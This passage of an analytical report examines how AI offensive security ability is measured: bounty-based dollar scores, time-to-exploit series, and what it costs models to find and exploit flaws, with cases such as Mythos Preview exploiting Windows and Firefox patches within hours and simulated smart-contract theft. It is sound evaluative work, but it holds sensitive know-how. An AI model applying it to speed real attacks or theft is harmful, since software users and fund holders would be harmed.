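| **Total** | | **19 flaws, $68,000** | **25 flaws, $57,500** |

DeepSeek found fewer but more serious flaws than Grok, which is a good reason to prefer the dollar ranking here. But that ranking depends on Microsoft's payout schedule. If the top rate were below $4,500 instead of $8,000, Grok would rank above DeepSeek with the same findings.

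The estimates are also probably higher than what Microsoft would pay. Kim and colleagues use the maximum payout for each type of flaw and say that the totals are not actual or expected payments. Their combined figure of $661,000 for seven models counts a flaw once for each model that found it, but a bounty programme would pay for it only once.

### Where payouts depart from value to an attacker

Payouts do influence what researchers report. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its rewards by at least 20%, and compared the 12 weeks before and after. Valid reports fell in 73% of the programmes, and the average decline was 22%. This suggests that some researchers move elsewhere when the bounty drops. But there was no comparison group, and reports might have fallen anyway if companies cut rewards after researchers had found the easy flaws. HackerOne also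 has a commercial interest in high rewards.

The effect on the most serious flaws is less clear. According to HackerOne's report, critical reports dropped by half. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, writes instead that critical reports declined in 50% of programmes. If Williams is right, the other half saw no decline, and the figure is little evidence of any effect.

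Severity explains only part of a bounty's size. BountyBench lists a severity score from 0 to 10 for each flaw, and two of its MLflow flaws score 10. One earned $30,485 and the other $4,500, though researchers reported them only about three months apart. Flaws scored at 7.5 earned from $250 to $2,162. These differences may reflect the sponsor's budget, the quality of the report or a change in the payout schedule, none of which makes a flaw more useful to an attacker.

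Payouts also don't reliably track how hard flaws are for AI to find. In HackerOne's survey, researchers most often named business logic errors as the flaws AI tools are worst at identifying. These are mistakes in a program's rules, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse. Valid reports of them rose by 19% in the year while total payouts for them fell by 5%, so the average payment dropped by about a fifth, to $1,131. A model that became good at finding these flaws would gain an unusual ability, but its dollar score would rise only modestly.

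Shakevsky and colleagues tested their coding agents on the BountyBench flaws and on 20 flaws from CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 67% of the bounty flaws but only 40% of the exploited ones. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex found about 60% of each. The exploited set is small, but Claude Code's results suggest that a model good at finding bounty flaws may not be equally good at finding the ones attackers use.

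Bounties come closest to measuring harm when an attacker can steal money directly. A cryptocurrency company can compare a reward with the funds a flaw exposes, which may help explain the high figures in HackerOne's table. SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency, measures value by the money a model could take rather than by bounties. Flaws in most software don't expose a specific sum of money. A flaw in a hospital's records system could cause enormous harm, but any bounty the hospital offers depends on what it can afford and what it gains from a fix.

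BountyBench acknowledges that its dollar totals do not account for the harm attacks could cause. It assigns dollar values to finding and fixing flaws, because bounty programmes pay for both, but not to exploiting known flaws (the Exploit task), which is the closest of the three to an attacker's work. C-Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest exploit score of any agent in May 2025, but that score added nothing to its dollar total.

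## Time to exploit as a measure of attacker speed

Prices and bounties show what people will pay for a flaw, but not how soon anyone attacks with it. For a single flaw, the time to exploit is a subtraction:

time to exploit = date of the first known attack − date the clock starts

Time to exploit can be counted from the release of a patch. If a company releases a patch on 1 March and the first known attack comes on 11 March, the time to exploit is 10 days. If investigators later discover that someone used the flaw on 19 February, the figure becomes −10 days. A negative time means that attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, but it doesn't measure how long they took to write the exploit.

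The average time to exploit also depends on when the measurement starts, what counts as the first attack, which flaws are in the sample, and whether the average is a mean or a median. Security companies make these choices differently, and their averages for 2025 range from −7 to 120 days.

### What the published figures measure

The best-known series of time-to-exploit figures comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Mandiant measures from when a patch becomes available. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's own summary, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

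Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to the day CISA adds it to its KEV list, which may come well after the first attack. If CISA's staff processed reports faster, the median would fall even if attackers did nothing differently.

VulnCheck keeps its own, larger KEV list and measures time to exploit from the day the CVE entry is published. Its headline figure is the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before that day. Garrity (2026) cautions in *State of Exploitation 2026* that not all the flaws exploited on the day of publication are zero-days. A CVE entry can come out after the first public warning, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some of the flaws had been disclosed in public advisories.

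Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures from disclosure to the first observed attack and takes the mean.

| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant and Google | Patch release | First known attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication of the flaw | Listing by CISA | Median of 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | 24% on or before publication in 2024, 29% in 2025, 23% in early 2026 |
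| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed attack | Mean of 745 days in 2020, 44 in 2025 |

Time-to-exploit figures differ in which flaws they sample as well as in how they measure time. Flashpoint finds that N-days make up over 80% of the exploited flaws it has tracked in the past four years, whereas 70% of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 count were zero-days. The 44-day figure that the press quotes for 2025 is Flashpoint's, so it does not contradict Mandiant's −7 days. Mandiant's mean for 2020 and early 2021 was also 44 days, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*.

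Headlines also report times as short as 2.1 days or 10 hours. Such a short time could be a median for only the newest flaws, the time until exploit code appeared rather than until an attack, or the time a model took to write an exploit in a laboratory test. None of these measurements can be added to the series that began with Mandiant's 63 days.

The choice between mean and median matters even within one company's data. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that Rapid7's mean was 28.5 days in 2025, nearly six times its median. A few flaws that attackers began exploiting late can cause a gap that large.

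*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that both of VulnCheck's figures fell in the first half of 2026. The drop in the share of vulnerabilities exploited on or before publication looks like a slowdown, but the drop in the median time to exploit looks like a speed-up. The full distribution, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows how both figures could fall at once.

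| First evidence of attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before CVE publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1–2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2–4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws exploited within a year of publication, but not immediately, rose from 35% to 47%, while the shares exploited immediately and very late both fell. Even in 2026, attackers first used about one flaw in nine more than four years after its publication, so the distribution is too wide for a single average to describe.

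### How the mean can fall without faster attackers

Take ten invented flaws. Attackers exploit seven of them 5 days after the patch and the other three 35 days before it.

mean = (7 × 5 − 3 × 35) / 10 = −7 days

The mean time to exploit is the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025, but the median is +5 days because attackers exploited most of these flaws five days after the patch. The table varies one factor at a time.

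| Version of the example | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Seven N-days at +5 days, three zero-days at −35 | −7 | +5 |
| Nine N-days and only one zero-day | +1 | +5 |
| Attackers exploit each patch in 1 day instead of 5 | −9.8 | +1 |
| Makers take 20 days longer to patch each zero-day | −13 | +5 |
| Investigators trace each zero-day attack back another 20 days | −13 | +5 |

Making attackers five times as fast at exploiting patches lowers the mean time to exploit by less than three days. Adding two zero-days, slowing down the software makers or improving the investigations lowers it by six to eight days. A mean measured from the patch is therefore a poor measure of how quickly attackers write exploits, which is the ability that exploit benchmarks test.

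Mandiant's real figures show a similar shift towards zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the mean time to exploit fell from 32 days in 2021–22 to 5 days in 2023. Over the same period, the share of zero-days rose from about 62% to 70%, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. This rise was one reason for the fall, but Mandiant also found that attackers were exploiting N-days sooner after disclosure.

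Zero-days made up more than half of the flaws in each of these counts, so attackers exploited the median flaw before the patch. This was already true at the start of the series. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, and attackers exploited only 42% of them after the patch.

The mean was still 63 days, probably because a few flaws were first exploited only after years. Metrick and colleagues mention one from 2010 that nobody had seen exploited until 2019. A nine-year delay in one of 60 flaws adds about 55 days to the mean, so this flaw accounts for most of the 63 days if Mandiant included it.

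The first study could include such old flaws because it covered any flaw exploited during the period. The later studies covered only flaws disclosed in 2021–22 and in 2023, so they could not include a nine-year wait. Some of the fall from 63 days may therefore come from this change in the sample.

### Whether the fall shows AI at work

Much of the fall came before AI models could do this work. Mandiant's mean had halved by 2021–22. Resilient Cyber reports that the median in another series, the Zero Day Clock, fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 in 2021. Fast attacks are not new either. Metrick and colleagues found two flaws that attackers exploited within hours of the patch, and nine that they exploited on a large scale within two days of someone publishing exploit code.

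Flashpoint's figures are better evidence for an effect of AI, because the decline became steeper around the time more capable models arrived. According to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44*, the mean time to exploit fell by 22% to 30% a year from 2020 to 2023, to 296 days. It then fell by about 60% in each of the next two years.

But a counting problem could also explain the timing. A flaw enters these averages only once someone has exploited it, so they don't yet include recent flaws that attackers will exploit late. If attackers exploit half of a year's flaws after 10 days and the other half after 700, the final mean is 355 days, but a mean calculated at the end of that year includes only the first half and comes to 10. If Flashpoint groups flaws by the year of disclosure, its figures for 2024 and 2025 will rise as it records later attacks.

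Tom's Hardware describes the Zero Day Clock's chart as showing that no current flaw remains unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of the previous year's flaws. The chart covers only flaws with known exploitation. It leaves out a flaw published last month that attackers will first use next year, so the line for the newest flaws is bound to drop quickly.

Detection has also changed. In 2025, VulnCheck began using decoy machines that record attacks and took in many more reports from CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data. In the first half of 2026, CrowdSec and Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress, were the first to report 134 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Additional observers shorten the measured time by catching attacks earlier, but they can also lengthen it by finding attacks on old flaws that nobody was watching.

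VulnCheck also issues CVE entries, and it issued 81 of the entries for flaws it listed in 2025. If it wrote all 81 after seeing attacks, they would make up nearly a third of the 256 flaws exploited on or before publication, and for those flaws the time between attack and entry would depend on how quickly VulnCheck issued the entry. That share is an upper limit, since some of the entries came from VulnCheck's own research.

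People who investigate break-ins have been cautious about blaming AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Both assessments could miss much of attackers' AI use, because an investigator can recover an exploit from a victim's computer without being able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

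By November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) had described a shift towards attacks that run without human direction. This would be a larger change than faster exploit writing, but it came too late to explain the decline in time to exploit that began in 2018.

### How quickly a model can exploit a patch

Incident data rarely show which attackers used AI, but an experiment can measure how much time AI could save them. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic gave its models recent security patches and measured how long they took to attack the unpatched software. A patch helps an attacker because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was.

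The experiment used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models received the change to the source code. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so for Windows they received the compiled program from before and after the patch, a partial reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's public advisory. The models had no internet access. Anthropic chose Windows flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, and the reported times come from the fastest successful attempt.

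| Claude Mythos Preview | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger, causing a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last crash | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The Windows result of 18 out of 21 counts crashes. For eight of the 21 flaws, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the system. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, and the eight cost about $15,700 in model fees.

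Only the strongest model could do this reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the Windows flaws but turned none into a full exploit. On Firefox, it triggered 11 flaws and exploited two. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, models that differed modestly at finding crashes differed greatly at exploiting them.

The exploits would not have been complete attacks on most victims. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser, so the models never had to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, so the models would speed up a whole attack less than they speed up exploit writing.

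Anthropic's historical comparison also appears to contain a mistake. It cites Mandiant's 2020 study as finding that 16 of the 25 flaws exploited after a patch took a month or more to exploit. But in that study, Metrick and colleagues report that attackers exploited 12% of their 60 flaws in the first week after the patch and another 15% within the month, which is about 16 of those 25. Human attackers were therefore faster than Anthropic's comparison suggests, and AI saves less time, though hours are still far less than weeks.

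Defenders also need much longer than a few hours to install a patch. Windows Autopatch, a service that updates companies' computers automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and doesn't force a restart until day 11. The gap is worse for Firefox, because Mozilla puts each fix in its public source code before it releases the updated browser. For the patches in the experiment, the median time between the two was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing in the source code, 18 days before the release.

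If an attacker did the same and Mandiant started the clock at the browser's release, the attack would count as a zero-day with a time to exploit of about −18 days, even though the attacker had learned of the flaw from its fix. Some negative times could therefore reflect fast work on public fixes. The published averages do not separate these cases from those in which attackers discovered the flaw themselves.

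The experiment also tested Microsoft's exploitability ratings, which listed 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues note that the ratings assume a human attacker. Broker prices and time-to-exploit figures from before attackers had such models have the same limitation.

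### More flaws, and more of them exploited

If attackers have adopted this method, more flaws should come under attack shortly after publication. VulnCheck's data provide some support, with 75 flaws first exploited 1–31 days after publication in half a year, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. But the number exploited on or before publication fell slightly, from 128 per half-year to 116. The two groups combined rose only 14%, and some flaws may have moved into the later group because their CVE entries came out sooner. Garrity, who groups flaws by publication date, finds that about 200 came under attack within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

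The number of recorded flaws has grown much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Zero Day Clock adds that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the count would have grown somewhat without any extra searching.

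Cornelißen also reports that the share of CVEs that are exploited has stayed near 1.4%. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total number of CVEs doubles. Applied to 100,222 CVEs, 1.4% is about 1,400 exploited flaws, while VulnCheck listed 884 in all of 2025.

The 1,400 may be too high. VulnCheck had listed 495 flaws by the end of June, and Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, had 674 by the end of August. Either exploitation jumped in the autumn, or the 1.4% dates from the first half of the year and the share has since dropped. The share had already been falling, from 2.7% in late 2023, because the number of CVEs was growing faster than the number of attacks. Since exploitation often begins months or years after publication, many of 2026's flaws have not had time to be exploited and listed.

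Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers the same period, January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises Google's report as an increase in exploitation of "almost 100%", which is more than these counts support. Monthly disclosures did more than double, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

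The exploited share in Google's report is 0.23%, a sixth of VulnCheck's. The two companies calculate their shares from different counts, and VulnCheck also reports another ratio.

| Share | Exploited flaws | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Garrity) | Flaws of any age first seen exploited in early 2026 | CVEs published in the same six months |
| 1% (VulnCheck) | Flaws from 2025 exploited by the end of that year | CVEs published in 2025 |
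| 0.23% (Markovic) | Flaws from 2026 that Google saw exploited by August | Flaws disclosed in the same eight months |

Google's share is lower partly because Google covers a narrower range of attacks. It recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, while VulnCheck recorded 495 in six. A third of the flaws VulnCheck recorded were in website-building software, mostly WordPress plugins.

The reports agree when their definitions are kept separate. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, about 0.26% of that year's CVEs. By Google's count, that share fell slightly in 2026, while the monthly number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds. Defenders have more exploited flaws to deal with, among a much larger number of new flaws. CISA's stricter list also grew. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.

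N-days also make up a larger share of the flaws under attack. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from Google's totals leaves about 2.6 N-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, or two and a half times as many. Flaws that Google rates as high risk went from 28 in a year to 75 in eight months. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and announcements because this is easier than discovering zero-days (Greig, 2026). Anthropic's experiment would lead us to expect the same.

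Defenders' use of AI might also have contributed, by making more flaws public. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw six groups of attackers using it within seven days of its disclosure. That case is unusual. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general.

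Mandiant's mean can rise, as though attackers had slowed down, when they exploit more N-days and do so faster. If attackers in the invented example exploited 14 N-days instead of 7, and did it in 1 day instead of 5, while the three zero-days stayed the same, the mean would rise from −7 days to (14 × 1 − 3 × 35) / 17, or about −5.4 days.

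## What it costs a model to find or exploit a flaw

In 2026, researchers reported using AI to find serious flaws for about $4, $25 and $50. These amounts are far below broker prices, but they exclude most of the work. A single flaw can have four different costs: the fee for the one model run that found it, the fees for the whole search, the cost of checking and reporting the results, and the cost of making a reliable exploit.

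Suppose someone runs a model 100 times at $10 a run, and one run finds a flaw. An engineer spends $2,000 worth of time separating it from false alarms and reporting it. Making an exploit that works every time costs another $8,000.

| What the figure includes | Cost |
|---|---|
| The successful run | $10 |
| The whole search | $1,000 |
| The search, checking and reporting | $3,000 |
| All of that and a reliable exploit | $11,000 |

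A headline could accurately cite any of these figures. The relevant one depends on who is paying, because a software maker doesn't need a reliable exploit and an attacker doesn't need to write a report.

### The OpenBSD search

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic had made about 1,000 runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total.

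Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. An average run cost about $20, so someone with $50 could have afforded two or three. If every run had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, that person would have found it about one time in 400. The amount to budget is

expected cost = cost per run ÷ chance that a run succeeds = $20 ÷ 0.001 = $20,000

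If each run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 1,000 runs costing $20,000 would still miss it 37% of the time. That chance is a guess based on a single success, so the 95% interval for the expected cost is wide, from about $3,600 to $790,000. In practice, the chance varied between runs because Anthropic pointed them at different files and started with the most promising ones.

The search also produced several dozen other findings. If that means 36 to 60, the average cost was roughly $330 to $540 per finding. This average is useful to OpenBSD's developers, who want to fix as many flaws as possible. But the crash flaw was the most serious one the search found, so anyone who wanted a flaw at least that serious would have had to pay the full $20,000. Brokers also don't pay high prices for flaws that only crash machines.

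Other searches had similar limits. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and found several flaws. It describes one of them, a 16-year-old flaw, in detail and expects it would be hard to exploit. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them from outside the machine. It did write exploits that give full control of the machine to someone who already has an account on it.

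Costs also rise steeply for the hardest flaws in a set. In Anthropic's experiment with Firefox patches, Mythos Preview triggered its first 13 flaws within 40 minutes but did not trigger the 14th until about three hours had passed. The average cost of the flaws a model has already found therefore likely underestimates the cost of the next one.

### Checking what a model reports

Someone has to check whether each flaw a model reports is real, new and serious. Google's records show roughly how much work this takes. BigSleep, its AI system for finding flaws, reviews new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine every day. Google also runs Fuzzilli, a conventional tool called a fuzzer, which feeds the engine huge numbers of generated programs to find ones that crash it. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares six months of reports from both.

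| April to September 2026 | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 441 | 316 |
| Classified as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 45 | 37 |

About one in ten BigSleep reports led to a vulnerability being fixed, though many of the others described real bugs with little effect on security. If an engineer spent an hour on every report, at $100 an hour, checking would cost about $980 per fixed vulnerability, excluding model fees. The real figure may be lower, because Google's software closes some reports automatically. Sorting Fuzzilli's output was not obviously easier, since about 21% of its reports classified as vulnerabilities led to a fix, compared with 47% of BigSleep's. Groß thinks it is too early to compare the two tools' cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either to reduce costs.

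Checking reports is cheapest for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, because a standard testing tool detects them automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 such reports produced by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. No equivalent tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, so a person has to work out what the program should have done.

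Anthropic still hired professionals to check serious findings before reporting them. They reviewed 198 reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as Mythos Preview, so the model could probably take over some of the sorting. Xint's *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026) lists other human work behind Anthropic's results, including choosing targets and managing disclosure. Xint has a reason to emphasise these tasks because it sells a product that automates them, but it is right that they add to the cost, and the $20,000 for OpenBSD covers only the model runs.

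### Making a reliable exploit

Three companies described attacks on Chrome that they built with AI in 2026.

In April, Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* reported spending $2,283 on model fees and about 20 hours of a person's time to exploit a flaw that Google had already patched. At $100 an hour, that time would have cost nearly as much as the model. Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, and the person eventually took over choosing the flaw and picked one that looked workable. The fees are close to those in Anthropic's Windows patch experiment, where eight exploits cost about $2,000 each.

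Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a harder project, a chain of five previously unknown flaws, which took about three months of part-time work. The chain was complete by early May but failed too often, so the team spent a couple more weeks tuning it until it worked almost every time. A buyer who needs an exploit to work on the first try pays partly for those extra weeks. Calif received $117,000 in bounties for the flaws.

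In the fastest case, from August, the security company XBOW built a chain of three flaws in six days, and Google paid $250,000 for it (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026, *Zero to Calc in Six Days*). XBOW estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. That is two to three years of one person's work, or $600,000 to $900,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year.

XBOW has a stake in this result because it sells AI security testing, but Google's payment is good evidence that the chain worked. The six-day figure is a little like the $50 one in that it leaves out other work. XBOW had already spent two months on an earlier submission, which presumably helped with the second. The figure also doesn't show how much money the team spent, and the fees could have been large because many agents were working in parallel.

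In January, before any of these projects had finished, Heelan (2026) predicted in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how much model output it could buy, not how many hackers it employed. XBOW's result fits this prediction better than Hacktron's does. But skilled people were still part of the cost in both cases, because XBOW's staff divided the work into narrower tasks instead of asking one agent for the whole chain, and Hacktron's researcher had to choose the flaw.

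### The $25 exploit and the $500,000 price

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress sites, which became known as wp2shell. Kues describes the work in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). RCE stands for remote code execution, or running commands on someone else's machine over a network. The article's full title adds that Kues found one with $25. Two days later, Pixee's newsletter made the same comparison in its headline, *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026).

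The $25 is a share of the $200 Kues paid for a monthly subscription, based on the work using half of one week's allowance. The same work might have cost much more at pay-per-use rates, and a new customer would have to buy the whole month. Up to four agents worked for a little over ten hours in total. Kues then needed a day to understand what the model had done and prepare a report. If that day were eight hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $800, or 32 times the model fee.

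Like the $50 for OpenBSD, the $25 covers only a successful search. If 100 researchers had each spent $25 on a similar search and only Kues had found anything, the cost would have been $2,500 per exploit chain. That is still far below what brokers offer, so wp2shell would have been cheap to find even if many failed searches went unreported.

Kues does not name a broker for the $500,000, but it matches Crowdfense's listed price for remote code execution on WordPress, the highest of several prices for this kind of exploit. SecurityWeek reports that Zerodium usually offered $100,000 and temporarily raised this to $300,000. Zerodium required the exploit to work on a default installation, target WordPress itself rather than an add-on, and need no login or user action. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded an anonymous seller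 asking $105,000 for an exploit with the same features. That is an unverified asking price, and the exploit may not have existed.

The wp2shell exploit meets Zerodium's technical conditions, so the $25 cost and the $500,000 price are for the same kind of exploit. But a broker also pays for secrecy and exclusivity, and Kues reported the flaws to WordPress. If Kues had instead spent $4,000 worth of time preparing the exploit for sale and received $100,000, the sale would have brought in about 25 times the cost, not 20,000 times. That margin is still very large, but it might not last once other sellers can do the same.

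Attackers did not have to pay to search for the flaw. WordPress released the patch on Friday 17 July and forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Searchlight Cyber had warned its own customers two days earlier. It withheld the technical details until Monday, but by then Calif and Hacktron had each reproduced the full exploit chain. Decoy machines recorded the first attempted attacks over the weekend, according to Tenable. On Monday, Ullrich's *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) told site owners to check immediately whether they were vulnerable. The time from patch to exploit was therefore between one and three days.

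The attacks quickly became widespread. Pixee reports that one security company's decoys logged tens of thousands of attempts and more than 100 administrator accounts that attackers had created. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) counts more than 741,000 blocked requests from a single address. Blocked requests are not successful break-ins, and one attacker can send a huge number of them for almost nothing.

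### Smart contracts, where the stolen money can be counted

The value of wp2shell depends on what a buyer would have paid. Testers can measure value more directly with flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Such a flaw can let an attacker take the money, so a tester can simulate the theft and count the proceeds.

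In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the model gets the contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain as it was at the time, and up to an hour. It succeeds if its balance of the blockchain's currency grows by at least 0.1 units. The copy shows immediately whether the theft worked, so the results need little human checking. The researchers also ran models on new contracts with no known flaws.

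| Contracts | Models | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 past targets | Ten models together | 207 | $550.1 million |
| 34 targets attacked after the models' training data ended | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together | 19 | $4.6 million |
| 2,849 new contracts | GPT-5 | 2 | $3,694 |

The models may have remembered published accounts of the older attacks, so the $550.1 million is weak evidence of their ability. The $4.6 million mostly avoids that problem, but two contracts account for 92% of it. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, including $3.5 million through one flaw. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw but took only $1.12 million, because it attacked fewer of the places where the flaw occurred. Xiao and colleagues use this example to argue for scoring in dollars, since both exploits would count equally in a success rate.

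Dollar scores also have the opposite weakness. The researchers found that an exploit's earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had no meaningful relationship to the exploit's complexity. A model can therefore multiply its score by solving one easy problem in a rich contract. In the study, total takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in a year, doubling about every 1.3 months. Without the two richest contracts, the final total would be about $370,000, and takings would have doubled roughly every two months.

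Of the three tests, the search of new contracts is the closest to what an attacker would have to do. The researchers started with 9.4 million contracts created on one blockchain in six months. They kept the 2,849 that implemented a standard kind of token, had been traded recently, had published code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. GPT-5 examined each of these once, which cost $1.22 per contract on average and $3,476 in total.

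profit per flaw = $3,694 / 2 − $3,476 / 2 = $1,847 − $1,738 = $109

The total profit of $218 would not pay for the researchers' time, and it depended on luck. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so missing it would have left a loss of about $2,300. At the contract's peak in June, the same flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000. Because the search found only two flaws, the cost per flaw is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about $480 to $14,000. The search shows that a model can earn more than its fees by finding and exploiting new flaws, but not that an attacker could rely on making a profit this way.

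The simulated values seem realistic. Four days after the models found the smaller flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, close to the roughly $1,200 taken in the simulation.

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that these abilities could enable. Smart contracts are a tiny part of the world's software, each attempt lasted at most an hour, and better models would take more, all of which supports their claim. But the figure doesn't measure how much harm models would add. Human attackers had already robbed every contract in the benchmark, so if models had got there first, the owners might have lost no more than they did. The researchers had also picked out the vulnerable contracts in advance, so the models didn't have to search for them, which is the expensive part of the work. The $4.6 million is a reasonable minimum for what the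 models could technically have stolen from these contracts, but the extra harm could be anything from zero upwards.

Later tests produced larger totals. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench, where it beat every other model tested. The update used only 12 exploits, all reported since the start of the year, so one contract holding a lot of money could again decide the ranking. In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past attacks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profit at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in total.

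That is a return of about 120,000 to one, whereas GPT-5's search of new contracts barely broke even. Better models may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the choice of contracts. Huang and colleagues' set included only contracts that someone had already found worth robbing. Among the new contracts, GPT-5 found one exploitable flaw for about every 1,400 it examined. At $2.39 each, examining that many would cost about $3,400, and the flaw it found might be worth only $1,000.

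### How fast the cost is falling

Xint tested seven publicly available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. It says the flaw was not in their training data. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* gives these results:

| Date | Result | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Not found after 25 hours | $350 |
| July 2026 | Found | $43 |
| September 2026 | Found in 13 minutes | $4.24 |

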